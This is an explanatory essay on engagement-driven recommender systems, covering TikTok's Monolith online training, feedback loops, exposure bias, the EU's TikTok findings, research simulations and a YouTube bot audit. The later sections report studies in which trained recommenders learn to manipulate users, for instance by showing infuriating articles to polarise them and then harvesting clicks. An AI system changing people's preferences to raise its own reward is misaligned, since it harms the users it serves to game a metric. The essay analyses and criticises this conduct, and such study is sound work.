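Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl. This is kind if the bowl held salad, but if it held crisps, the guests may have been hoping he would take it away.

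Suppose a video platform's salad is cookery lessons, with *v* = 2, *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.2, and its junk food is celebrity gossip, with *v* = 1.5, *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.6. *W* is 1. In the model, a random mixture of the two behaves like a single type of content with the average of their values.

| Feed | Wanted items | Surplus items | Session length | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
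| Cookery only | 5 | 0.25 | 5.25 | 4.75 |
| Half cookery, half gossip | 5 | 0.67 | 5.67 | 3.08 |
| Gossip only | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.00 |
| Gossip, harder to put down (*p* = 0.7) | 5 | 2.33 | 7.33 | 0.17 |
| Cookery, more to enjoy (*q* = 0.85) | 6.67 | 0.25 | 6.92 | 6.42 |

An engineer who could show either kind of video and judged by session length would move this user from cookery to gossip, taking away nearly four fifths of the benefit. Making the gossip harder to stop watching would look like another success by that measure, but at *p* = 0.75 the expected benefit is negative and the user stops coming. Within cookery, though, session length is a good guide, because the improved lessons keep people watching longer by giving them more of what they want.

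Surveys could expose the difference if engineers compared satisfaction between feeds, as they could in an A/B test, rather than between long and short sessions on one feed. For the gossip feed, Kleinberg and colleagues' formula gives an average benefit of about 0.3 for sessions of three items and 1.4 for sessions of ten, because a person who stays for ten items has probably been enjoying most of them. Yet moving the same person from cookery to gossip lengthens the average session and does harm.

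They can also learn from small changes to the design. A suggested break gives the reflective self a chance to leave. If it cuts viewing sharply, people were probably watching items they no longer wanted. If autoplay (starting the next video automatically) lengthens gossip sessions much more than science sessions, the gossip probably has the higher *p*. Another option is to ask people how long they had wanted to stay. In the example, the gossip viewer wanted five items and watched 6.5. But a platform shouldn't aim only to minimise that gap, because the gap would be zero if nobody used the service.

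The number of suggestions beside a video can affect how long people watch. If each thumbnail has a 10 per cent chance of tempting the impulsive self, at least one of eight will do so 57 per cent of the time. More choice also helps the reflective self find something good, so an A/B test scored on session length may settle on too many suggestions. Kleinberg and colleagues also found opposite cases, in which more choice made people fussier and they watched less but got more out of it.

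### Return visits, and habit

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest counting how many people use a platform and how often, as well as measuring how long they stay. Return visits are useful evidence because, at least in their model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, and a person who expects to waste the evening can choose not to start.

In the model, a visit is worth making if

$$W<v\times\frac{\text{wanted items}}{\text{all items in the session}}$$

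The right-hand side is the average value of an item, including the surplus ones. Retention couldn't distinguish the feeds in the earlier A/B example because the user had the same alternative every day. Real alternatives vary, so suppose *W* is equally likely to be anything between 0.5, on a dull Sunday, and 2, on a day with friends in town.

| Feed | Average value per item | Days the user opens the app | Items per day |
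| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cookery only | 1.90 | 94% | 4.9 |
| Half cookery, half gossip | 1.54 | 70% | 3.9 |
| Gossip only | 1.15 | 44% | 2.8 |
| Gossip, harder to put down | 1.02 | 35% | 2.6 |
| Cookery, more to enjoy | 1.93 | 95% | 6.6 |

Ranking the feeds by return visits now gives the right order. Ranking them by total viewing time does too, as long as the engineers include the days when the user stayed away. If they average only over actual sessions, the feed with the gossip that is hardest to stop watching comes first again.

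But many people open an app without thinking, on the bus or in a queue. YouTube's help page advises creators to keep a sustained presence so that viewers come to treat a channel "as a routine they anticipate". A routine can be a sign that viewers value what they watch, as with a favourite weekly programme, but it can also continue after they stop valuing it. Kleinberg and colleagues' model assumes that users don't change, and they leave habit to future work.

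In the example, making the gossip harder to put down reduced visits from 44 to 35 per cent of days. Suppose that it also made the user open the app out of habit on 13 per cent of days, chosen at random, whether or not the visit was worthwhile. Visits would then return to their original level, and an A/B test scored on retention would show no harm. Replacing cookery with gossip caused a much larger loss, and habit would have to bring the user back on 89 per cent of days to hide it. Return visits are therefore a fairly reliable way to compare very different feeds, but not to judge the small changes that platforms usually test.

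Some visits are even weaker evidence of value. People who follow a link from a friend's message or tap a notification arrive without having decided to spend time on the platform. Engineers can exclude these visits by checking how they began, but they can't exclude habitual visits this way, because habitual and deliberate visits both begin with a tap on the app's icon.

An experiment could better separate the effect of habit from that of the current feed. A platform could give two groups different feeds for a few months, then move both to the same one. If the group whose earlier feed was harder to put down kept visiting more often, habit would be the most likely reason, since both groups would now have the same feed. The first week or two would be weak evidence, because people need time to notice the change. The engineers would also have to stop the new feed from using each group's earlier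 viewing history, or the two groups would still be watching different things.

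## TikTok: a ranking model updated within minutes of each click

TikTok learns mainly from how long people take to swipe each video away, whereas YouTube viewers often pick a video from a list. At the rate Narayanan assumed, a TikTok user sees about 350 videos an hour. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, has described a system that can learn from such signals within minutes. This helps a feed keep up with its users, but it also reacts to what people do long before anyone can find out whether they were glad they did it.

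### From a click to a changed model

Engineers traditionally train a model on stored data, then copy it to the servers that answer users, where it stays the same until the next copy. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) describe in *Monolith* how ByteDance shortened the time between copies. They argue that people's interests can change from one minute to the next, so their newest clicks best predict what they will do.

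Monolith starts with two streams of records. One contains the data about the user and each item that the model used to make its predictions, and the other contains what users did. A program called the joiner matches the records using a key unique to each request, and produces training examples that show whether a user clicked an item. Because a person may buy something days after seeing it, the joiner keeps recent records in memory and older ones on disk, so that it can still match late actions.

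People ignore far more items than they click on, so Monolith leaves many of the ignored ones out of its training data to reduce the imbalance. Without a correction, the model's predictions would be too high. If 2 per cent of items get a click and Monolith keeps one ignored item in ten, clicks make up 17 per cent of the training examples. Monolith corrects for this when it makes predictions, which brings the 17 per cent back down to 2.

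The model first trains on the stored data in a single pass. After launch, it continues training on new examples directly from live data, a process called online training. One set of servers trains the model and regularly sends updated parameters (the numbers the model has learned) to another set, which ranks items for users without interruption.

ByteDance's models usually take up several terabytes, too much to send every few minutes. Most of a model consists of lists of numbers, each describing one thing, such as a user or a video. A list changes only when the thing it describes appears in the data, so every few minutes Monolith sends only the lists that have changed. If 100,000 lists change in a minute, it sends about 400 megabytes. The neural network layers that turn these lists into predictions change much more slowly, so Monolith sends them once a day, when traffic is lowest.

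One person's click can therefore change a video's predicted scores for everybody within minutes. A feed can react to the person who clicked without online training. X's Phoenix, for example, does this by taking each user's recent actions as input.

### How much faster updating helped

Liu and colleagues tested different intervals on a public set of seven days of advertising data. They trained a model on the first five days and treated the last two as a live stream. The model predicted the clicks in each slice of the stream, then trained on that slice before moving to the next. They measured its predictions by AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen clicked item a higher score than a randomly chosen unclicked one, which is 50 per cent for guessing.

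| Time between updates | AUC with updates | AUC without updates | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 | 0.24 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 | 0.34 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 | 0.37 |

Shorter intervals did better each time, but updating every five hours already gave about two thirds of the gain from updating every half hour.

ByteDance also ran a live A/B test on one of its advertising models. Over seven days, online training improved AUC by 14 to 18 per cent compared with batch training. The gain in the simulation was less than half a per cent, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The live advertisements may have changed faster, or the batch-trained model may have been older.

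Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval between updates should be as short as possible. Their results are good evidence for online training but weaker evidence for updating by the minute, because the live test didn't compare intervals of minutes with intervals of hours, and the shortest interval in the simulation was 30 minutes. Short-video feeds may well gain more from frequent updates than advertisements do, since a video can become popular and fade within a day.

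AUC measures only how well the model predicts actions, so a model scores higher when it gets better at predicting which videos will keep a tired person awake.

### What outsiders know about TikTok's own system

The Monolith paper never mentions TikTok. It names one product, BytePlus Recommend, and gives short-video ranking as an example of a business that depends on quick feedback. TikTok may use Monolith or a successor, which would fit Narayanan's description of a model that a click can affect within minutes. But TikTok has published nothing comparable to X's code, so outsiders don't know its current weights or how often it updates its parameters.

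The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their recommenders create. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes TikTok's 2025 assessment, in which the company acknowledges that recommending videos based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing of some subjects may harm them even if every video follows the rules. TikTok calls such material "concentrated content". Its main remedy is a set of "dispersion models", which avoid recommending a series of similar videos on those subjects. TikTok doesn't say how many similar videos it allows in a row, only that it adjusts its tolerance as it learns more.

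The European Commission, which has seen internal TikTok documents and data, says the feed learns from engagement such as watching and liking, and prioritises viewing time over users' requests to see less of something.

### Feedback that arrives late or never

Frequent updates let the model correct some mistakes within minutes. If a video's first second is promising but the rest is not, people swipe it away, and the model can learn to show it less. A model that updates once a day would keep recommending it until its next update.

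That works because the system receives a swipe as quickly as a view. Regret may come the next day, and most people do nothing about it that a platform could record. Monolith can learn from a purchase made days later because the purchase is recorded with a key that links it to the item. When someone wakes up tired and wishes they had gone to bed earlier, there is no such record, so the system cannot correct for that regret.

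Leaving the app produces a record, but no key links that record to any one of the videos the person saw. Someone who watches for an hour a day sees more than 60,000 videos in six months.

A platform could ask people the next day about particular videos and feed their answers into the same stream. By then, the model would have updated hundreds of times on everyone's first reactions, and a popular video might have had most of its views.

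Human review is slower still. A two-week A/B test lasts about 20,000 minutes, and an online model keeps learning throughout, in both groups. The people who approve a change at the end are approving how the model learns, because the model itself will be different an hour later. Even a finished test can miss a harm, as happened with a ChatGPT update discussed later. Monolith saves a copy of its training servers every day, so engineers could in principle return to an earlier version, but only after noticing that something was wrong. By then the log would also contain many responses to the bad version.

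### How a feed can narrow by chance

When a recommender learns from reactions to its own choices, a small early difference can grow. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a self-reinforcing pattern in which the system shows a narrower range of items and users' interests shift, and it models the two effects separately. It finds conditions under which the loop becomes degenerate, then tests several standard algorithms on simulated users. This section concerns feeds that narrow even when the user's tastes stay fixed, and the next covers systems that score better by changing their users.

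Suppose a person likes football and gardening videos equally and is equally likely to click on either. The feed starts with one recorded click for each topic. It then picks each video's topic at random, with probability proportional to that topic's recorded clicks.

The first new click is equally likely to go to either topic. If it goes to football, football has two of the three clicks, so two thirds of the videos are about football and the next click has a two-thirds chance of going there too. After two new clicks, both may have gone to football, both to gardening, or one to each, and each of these results has a probability of one third.

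The same thing happens at every later stage. After *n* new clicks, the probability that exactly *k* of them went to football is

$$\binom{n}{k}\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The fraction is the probability of any one sequence with *k* football clicks, and the first factor counts such sequences. The answer doesn't depend on *k*, so every split is equally likely. In the long run football's share of the feed settles at a value that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100 per cent.

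One topic therefore ends up filling more than 90 per cent of the feed in a fifth of cases, and more than 75 per cent in half of them. From the clicks alone, most of these people would appear to have a strong preference, though none of them has any.

The risk is greatest when the system has little data. If each topic started with ten clicks instead of one, the chance of either ending above 75 per cent would be less than 2 per cent. Drift is therefore most likely for new users and newly discovered interests.

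Updating more often makes the drift worse in this example. The calculation so far assumes that the feed changes its proportions after every click. The table shows the results when the feed follows the same rule but waits for several clicks before each update.

| Clicks between updates | Standard deviation of football's final share | Chance that one topic ends above 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29 points | 20% |
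| 10 | 17 points | about 1% |
| 50 | 9 points | below 0.01% |

Waiting longer between updates helps because the feed shows both topics equally until the first update, so it collects a fair sample before favouring one. At six videos a minute, a user can click at most six times between updates if the model updates every minute, compared with a few hundred times if it updates daily.

A real ranking would behave somewhat differently, because it normally counts how often it has shown each topic as well as the clicks, and it chooses among far more than two topics. Some real rankings could narrow faster, though. A feed that always showed the topic with the most clicks would show only football after the first football click.

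### Correcting for what the feed didn't show

The football fan's log is misleading because the system selected what went into it. Researchers call this exposure bias. The system gets no data on items it didn't show, and little on those it showed rarely. Monolith has a mild form of this bias built in. To save memory, it gives an item its own list of numbers only after the item has appeared a certain number of times, and deletes lists that have been inactive for too long. Liu and colleagues report that rare items contribute little to the model's accuracy. That is true of the data they have, but those data contain little evidence of how users would respond to rarely shown videos if they saw them more often.

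In the two-topic example, the correction is to divide clicks by videos shown. If the person clicked on 90 of the 900 football videos in the feed and 10 of the 100 gardening videos, both topics have a click rate of 10 per cent.

Clicks per showing can overstate an item's appeal across all users when the system chooses who sees it. Suppose that half of 1,000 users enjoy woodworking. They would click on a certain woodworking video 20 per cent of the time, and the others 2 per cent of the time, for an overall average of 11 per cent. The recommender shows the video to each enthusiast with probability 0.9 and to each of the others with probability 0.1. It gets 90 clicks from 450 enthusiasts and one click from 50 others, for an apparent rate of 18 per cent.

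Inverse-propensity weighting divides each response by the probability that the system would show the item to that user:

$$\hat v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{shown}}\frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

Here *N* is the number of users, *y* is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the probability of showing the item. The 90 clicks count as 100 and the single click counts as 10, which gives the correct 11 per cent. The Google researchers in the previous section applied the same idea to surveys, with *p* as the probability of answering.

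The estimate is noisy because it depends heavily on that single click. If none of the others had happened to click, it would have been 10 per cent, and with two clicks it would have been 12. Capping the weights, as Google's researchers did, would reduce the noise but reintroduce some bias. If the system never showed the video to the others, weighting couldn't help, and the estimate would be 10 per cent, as though nobody outside the workshop would ever click.

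Recommenders therefore also need to explore, by showing some items to learn about them rather than because they score well. X does this when it lifts a little-seen post to about fifteenth place. *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (2020) attributes the 2019 work on degenerate loops to Google DeepMind and summarises its advice for slowing degeneration as random exploration over a large pool of candidates.

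If the rest of the system stays the same, exploration only slows the drift. Suppose the football and gardening feed chooses one video in ten by tossing a coin and still goes by click counts for the other nine. Each topic gets at least 5 per cent of the feed, and the shares tend back toward an even split. But once the feed has drifted, halving its distance from an even split takes about 1,000 times as many clicks as it has already recorded. Exploration works much better if the system uses it to compare click rates. After 1,000 videos, each topic would have been shown about 50 times by coin toss, which is enough for the system to detect that football isn't nine times as popular as gardening.

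Exploration and correct weighting both help the system estimate what people will click on or watch, but they don't help if that is the wrong thing to estimate. Suppose a woman watches 60 per cent of weight-loss clips to the end and 30 per cent of cookery clips, but would say the next day that she wished she had seen only cookery. With enough exploration and correct weighting, the system will learn those rates, and a feed ranked by them will favour weight loss. A cruder system might have kept showing her cookery for a long time because of a few lucky early clicks. Better estimates remove that luck, so the wrong target affects more people.

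### The European Commission's case

The European Commission has been investigating TikTok since February 2024 and has issued three sets of preliminary findings against it this year. The first, in February, concerned addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised" recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission said that constantly rewarding people with new videos can put them into "autopilot mode", and that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender.

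In July the European Commission added findings on the protection of minors, and on 6 November it issued preliminary findings on the ranking itself. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which the more a person interacts with a kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission faults both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its measures against it.

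Officials told journalists that, as far as they knew, no regulator had taken such action against an engagement-based recommender before. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. They deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. For example, a video of what someone eats in a day may be harmless on its own but harmful as one of several hundred watched in a row.

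They also concluded that TikTok's ways out of a rabbit hole don't work. The dispersion models are ineffective, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they prefer, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make the controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly.

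TikTok rejects all of this. In February a spokesperson called the findings on addictive design "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In a November statement quoted by Bot Mutiny, the company called the new findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted the platform's architecture and its commitment to safety. It added that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

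Outsiders can't yet judge who is right about the controls. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, and TikTok's published evidence doesn't address the question. Isola points out that TikTok supports its risk rating partly with figures on removing rule-breaking videos. The dispersion models deal with videos that follow the rules, so those figures don't measure whether someone is still getting a fifth video on the same theme.

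TikTok may have better evidence. In August US senators questioned the company about Chase Nasca, who died by suicide in 2022, aged 16, after the app had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to Bloomberg's account of an internal TikTok review, which Martin cites, he was in a control group of about 10 per cent of users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing that group with everyone else could show how much the changes reduced repetition, though not whether they would have saved him. The case also illustrates a danger of running a slow test on a feed that adapts quickly, because people in the control group go without the protection until the test ends.

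On 30 November the European Commission (2026) still described the November finding as preliminary. TikTok can inspect the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services before it decides. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement when they recommend content to children.

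If TikTok stopped using viewing time, it would lose the signal that requires the least thought from users, and "not interested" would count for more. It would also lose most of its data, and its recommendations would probably get worse for people who rarely press anything. The change wouldn't slow the feedback loop, since likes arrive as quickly as views. It also wouldn't protect someone with an eating disorder who asks for dieting videos. A working limit on repetition would matter more for that user, and the Commission could check whether the limit works by counting how many similar videos follow the first few.

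## Simulations: recommenders that score better by changing their users

The feeds in the previous section narrowed by chance, while their users' tastes stayed fixed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a recommender rewarded for clicks may learn to change its users' tastes. The way to get the most clicks, he wrote, is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so he expected this strategy to make users more extreme. The forum thread *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* reproduces his argument.

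Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, told a US Senate subcommittee that theoretical analysis and simulations support the claim. He added that platforms' secrecy prevents the large experiments needed to test it.

The claim is true only if what people see changes what they later click on, training credits the system for those later clicks, and training finds this strategy among all the others available. The person who started the forum thread accepted that a sophisticated enough system would do this, but doubted that current ones did. They argued that any gain from changing people would be indistinguishable from noise, and small compared with the gain from showing them what they already like. They also pointed out that introducing someone to an unfamiliar channel isn't the same as changing what they want.

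### One click or two

Suppose a recommender has two articles to show a left-wing user. She normally clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of right-wing ones, but a right-wing article annoys her so much that she has a 75 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article shown straight afterwards.

| First article | Second article | Chance of first click | Chance of second click | Expected clicks |
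| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left-wing | Left-wing | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Right-wing | Left-wing | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

A system that maximises the next click shows her a left-wing article both times, while one that maximises total clicks starts with the article she likes less because of how it changes her. Engineers can train the second kind by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns which ones lead to the most reward over a whole sequence.

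No single article is likely to have such a large effect, but a small effect can be enough if the sequence is long. Showing the right-wing article loses 0.3 clicks once. If it raised her chance of clicking on every later left-wing article by one percentage point, 30 of those articles would make up for that loss. At TikTok's pace of about 350 videos an hour, that would take about five minutes.

Noise is less of an obstacle than the forum post suggests. A platform needs about 38,000 later recommendations in each of two groups of users to distinguish a click rate of 41 per cent from one of 40 per cent, and a large platform collects that many almost at once. It is much harder to work out which of the hundreds of items a person saw caused the change, and that is probably the best reason to doubt that today's systems find such strategies.

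Many rankings are also close to the short-sighted kind. X's formula, for example, adds up the predicted actions on the post it is scoring. Such a system has no incentive to change its users, though it may still change them by accident. But platforms have been moving towards longer horizons. A reply in the forum thread notes that Facebook experimented with reinforcement learning for its notifications. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes optimising long-term engagement as a growing trend.

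### Short-sighted models and long-run selection

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that a recommender trained only on the next click can still have an incentive to change its users if engineers choose among models by their results. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. A news recommender judged on accuracy can improve by predicting its users better, but also by making their interests more predictable or by driving away users who are hard to predict.

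They tested this with a simple game in which a program decides each round whether to invest. Investing takes away half a point now and adds one point in the next round.

| | Doesn't invest now | Invests now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Didn't invest last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Invested last round | 0.5 | 0 |

A program that always invests scores 0 per round, while one that never invests scores −0.5. But in any single round, not investing scores half a point more than investing. Krueger and colleagues trained their programs on the current round's reward alone, so the programs should have learned not to invest, and with a simple training method they almost always learned this.

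The researchers then added population-based training, a common way of tuning models. Many programs train side by side, and at regular intervals copies of the best-scoring fifth replace the worst-scoring fifth. With this addition, many programs kept investing. Those that had invested in the previous round tended to have higher scores at selection, so they were copied more often, and this copying outweighed the effect of training on the current reward. Investing was more common in larger populations and when selection was more frequent.

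Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes failed the test even without outer selection. In three of five runs, it kept investing 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Each choice had usually been the same as the one before, and the program credited the current choice with the effects of the previous one, so investing could look as good as refusing.

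Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Users became more interested in a topic each time the site put it at the top of the page, and used the site less if they disliked what they saw there. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. The researchers had built some drift into the simulation, so the important result is that population-based training increased it. Among recommenders more than 60 per cent accurate, those trained this way changed their users more than equally accurate ones that were not.

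A platform selects models in a similar way when it runs A/B tests. Suppose engineers compare two models, both trained only to predict the next click. A quirk in one of them makes it show our left-wing user the right-wing article first. It gets 0.85 clicks to the other's 0.80, so the engineers keep it, even though neither model predicts the second click. This selection gets stronger as tests get longer, but it is much weaker than in the simulations, because a company compares only a few versions at a time and most of the differences between them have little to do with changing users.

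Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each program to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another program gets the return on its investment. This nearly eliminated investing in most versions of the game, but it didn't work well on the simulated news site. A platform could do something similar by reassigning users between the two arms of an A/B test every day. A model would then no longer score better in the test by changing people, but the test would also stop detecting slow harms, which are the main reason to measure retention.

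### Polarise first, satisfy later

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender that does look ahead. They define "user tampering" as influencing a person's opinions to get more engagement later. To identify it, they compare what a system learned to recommend with what it would have learned from the same training if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the recommendations would ever differ, the system is exploiting its influence. This test can be applied without deciding whether an algorithm can intend anything.

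Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political articles in a row, choosing each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Of the five simulated users, the most left-wing clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of the others, and the most right-wing does the same with right-wing articles. An article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

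The recommender was trained by Q-learning to maximise clicks over the whole sequence. With left-wing users, it learned to show centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter, which revealed the users' politics. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, though these got few clicks. By the second half the users were more partisan, and it showed them mainly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The simulation gave it no way to change the centrist user, and it showed that user what they liked. It followed the same three phases with partisan users whose click rates had not appeared in training.

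The researchers chose how strongly articles polarise people, and the result depends on that choice. If the system has already identified the most left-wing user, showing her 30 left-wing articles would bring an expected 12 clicks. If each right-wing article multiplied her chance of clicking on left-wing ones by 1.1, showing her seven right-wing articles and then 23 left-wing ones would bring about 18. But if the multiplier were below about 1.026, even one right-wing article would lose more clicks than it gained. In a sequence of 300 articles, the break-even multiplier falls to about 1.0025.

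Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommended articles at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It got about as many clicks. They take this as a sign that the training favours tampering even when a safer strategy would do about as well. However, about a third of the random articles would have come from the opposing side, so the alternative also polarised partisan users, though accidentally. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a recommender could have got as many clicks without changing its users.

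The harmful phase in this simulation would also be easy to miss. An auditor checking the feed for one-sidedness would see left-wing users getting plenty of right-wing articles and might well approve.

### Putting a price on changed preferences

Carroll, Russell and colleagues propose that engineers estimate how a recommender would change its users before releasing it. The researchers train a model on records of what users were shown and what they chose. The model infers each user's tastes at every step and predicts how those tastes would develop under a different recommender. Engineers can then penalise the recommender for changes they don't trust.

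To decide which changes to trust, Carroll and colleagues ask how much the user would have valued the chosen items with other tastes. They use the tastes the user started with, and the tastes the user would have developed if the feed had been random, which they call "natural preference shifts". The penalised recommender maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\big(x_t^{\top}u_t+\nu_1\,x_t^{\top}u_0+\nu_2\,x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{natural}}\big)\Big]$$

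Here *x* describes the item chosen at step *t*, and the *u*'s are the user's current, initial and natural tastes. Multiplying an item by a set of tastes gives the item's value to someone with those tastes. The two *ν*'s set the strength of the penalty, and in the experiments all three terms count equally. An ordinary engagement objective has only the first term, so it gives full credit for satisfying a preference the recommender has just created.

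The method was tested on simulated users whose tastes are represented as directions on a circle. All users start near 130 degrees, but users whose tastes lie at certain other angles choose more predictably, which makes them easier to serve. Users also drift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy.

| Recommender | Value by current tastes | By initial tastes | By natural tastes | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
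| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Looking ahead raised engagement by 31 per cent because it moved nearly everyone to the same small region of the circle, where they chose items that had no value by their original preferences. The short-sighted recommender moved people in the same direction, but not as far.

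With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the highest sum, as expected, because it was trained to maximise that sum. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but 5.28 is 30 per cent below 7.49, and few companies would accept such a drop voluntarily. However, 5.28 is only 8 per cent below the ordinary short-sighted recommender's score, so the loss would look much smaller to a platform that hadn't yet adopted long-horizon training.

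Those figures come from recommenders trained on the simulated users. A real platform would have to train and judge a recommender with the learned model of its users. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the penalised recommender still scored much higher, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The learned model ranked the two correctly, but it put the unpenalised recommender at 7.17, more than twice its true score.

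Russell cited this paper to the Senate as evidence for his claim. It shows that a recommender can learn to change its users, but Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which this would happen, and that not all real settings will be like it.

### Which changes are legitimate?

A feed that never changed anyone's preferences would be a poor one, because people discover new music, grow out of old jokes and change their minds when they hear a good argument. Krueger and colleagues therefore distinguish removing an incentive to change people from adding an incentive to keep them as they are, and they often prefer removing the first to adding the second. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe the problem with adding an incentive to keep people as they are. If a system rewards recommendations by a fixed model of a user's tastes, and she later becomes interested in politics of her own accord, it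 will keep showing her too little political content.

Comparing people with how they would have changed under a random feed is more flexible, but a random feed has effects too. It reflects whatever people upload, so if half the videos on a platform are junk, "natural" tastes will be those of someone whose feed was half junk. The comparison also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. If one user learns to enjoy chamber music and another learns to enjoy insults, and both end up equally far from where a random feed would have taken them, both recommenders receive the same penalty.

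Asking people doesn't fully settle the matter, because their answer may depend on when they are asked. The first user might have had no interest in chamber music before the change, and the second might be happy with the insults after it. It may be better to ask whether people would have agreed to the change if they had known how the feed would cause it. Many would accept a feed that sometimes plays them unfamiliar music in case they come to like it, but few would accept one that shows them infuriating articles so that they click more later. Even this test has a flaw, because people might refuse in advance to see evidence against a belief they cherish, yet be glad afterwards that they had seen it.

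Platforms already face an everyday version of this problem. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, imagines someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend is having tests. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing posts about the illness. He asks why last month's behaviour should count for more than what the person asks for today. In October Meta introduced Facebook controls that let users describe their interests in their own words, but Meta combines these instructions with its existing signals. Trattner asks what happens when the two conflict. If a user asks for less politics and then clicks on a political post, the click could mean that she has changed her mind or that she still has the habit she wanted help with.

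Looking ahead may also help users. *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* (Salvador, 2026) describes an economic model by Samsun Knight of the University of Toronto, in which repeated exposure changes people's tastes. In the model, a streaming service that optimises for immediate engagement can predict each choice accurately and still become less satisfying over time. Optimising over a longer period would favour offering more variety before people got bored.

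### Tests on YouTube

The simulations show what could happen if their assumptions hold. The closest thing to a real-world test is research on YouTube, which critics have long accused of leading people towards extreme politics.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, compared what real people watched with what they would have watched if they had only followed recommendations. They took the viewing histories of 125 people from a large panel of Americans, choosing mostly heavy viewers of far-right channels, who are rare. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the history. Of the other three, one followed the top recommendation in the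 sidebar, one a random recommendation from the sidebar and one a random recommendation from the homepage.

On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the person had watched. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos, and it stayed the same over the 60 videos. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. The sidebar's recommendations became moderate within about 30 videos. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90.

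This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommendations pull everyone towards extremes, at least since the company changed its algorithm in 2019. The study covered only desktop viewing and compressed months of it into two or three days. A larger limitation for Russell's claim is that bots have no preferences to change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the gap between a person and the bots to the person's preferences, but earlier recommendations may have helped form those preferences. The moderating effect isn't conclusive either, since Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender also gave partisan users less partisan articles while it was polarising them. That recommender later went back to partisan articles, however, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues found no such reversal with their bots.

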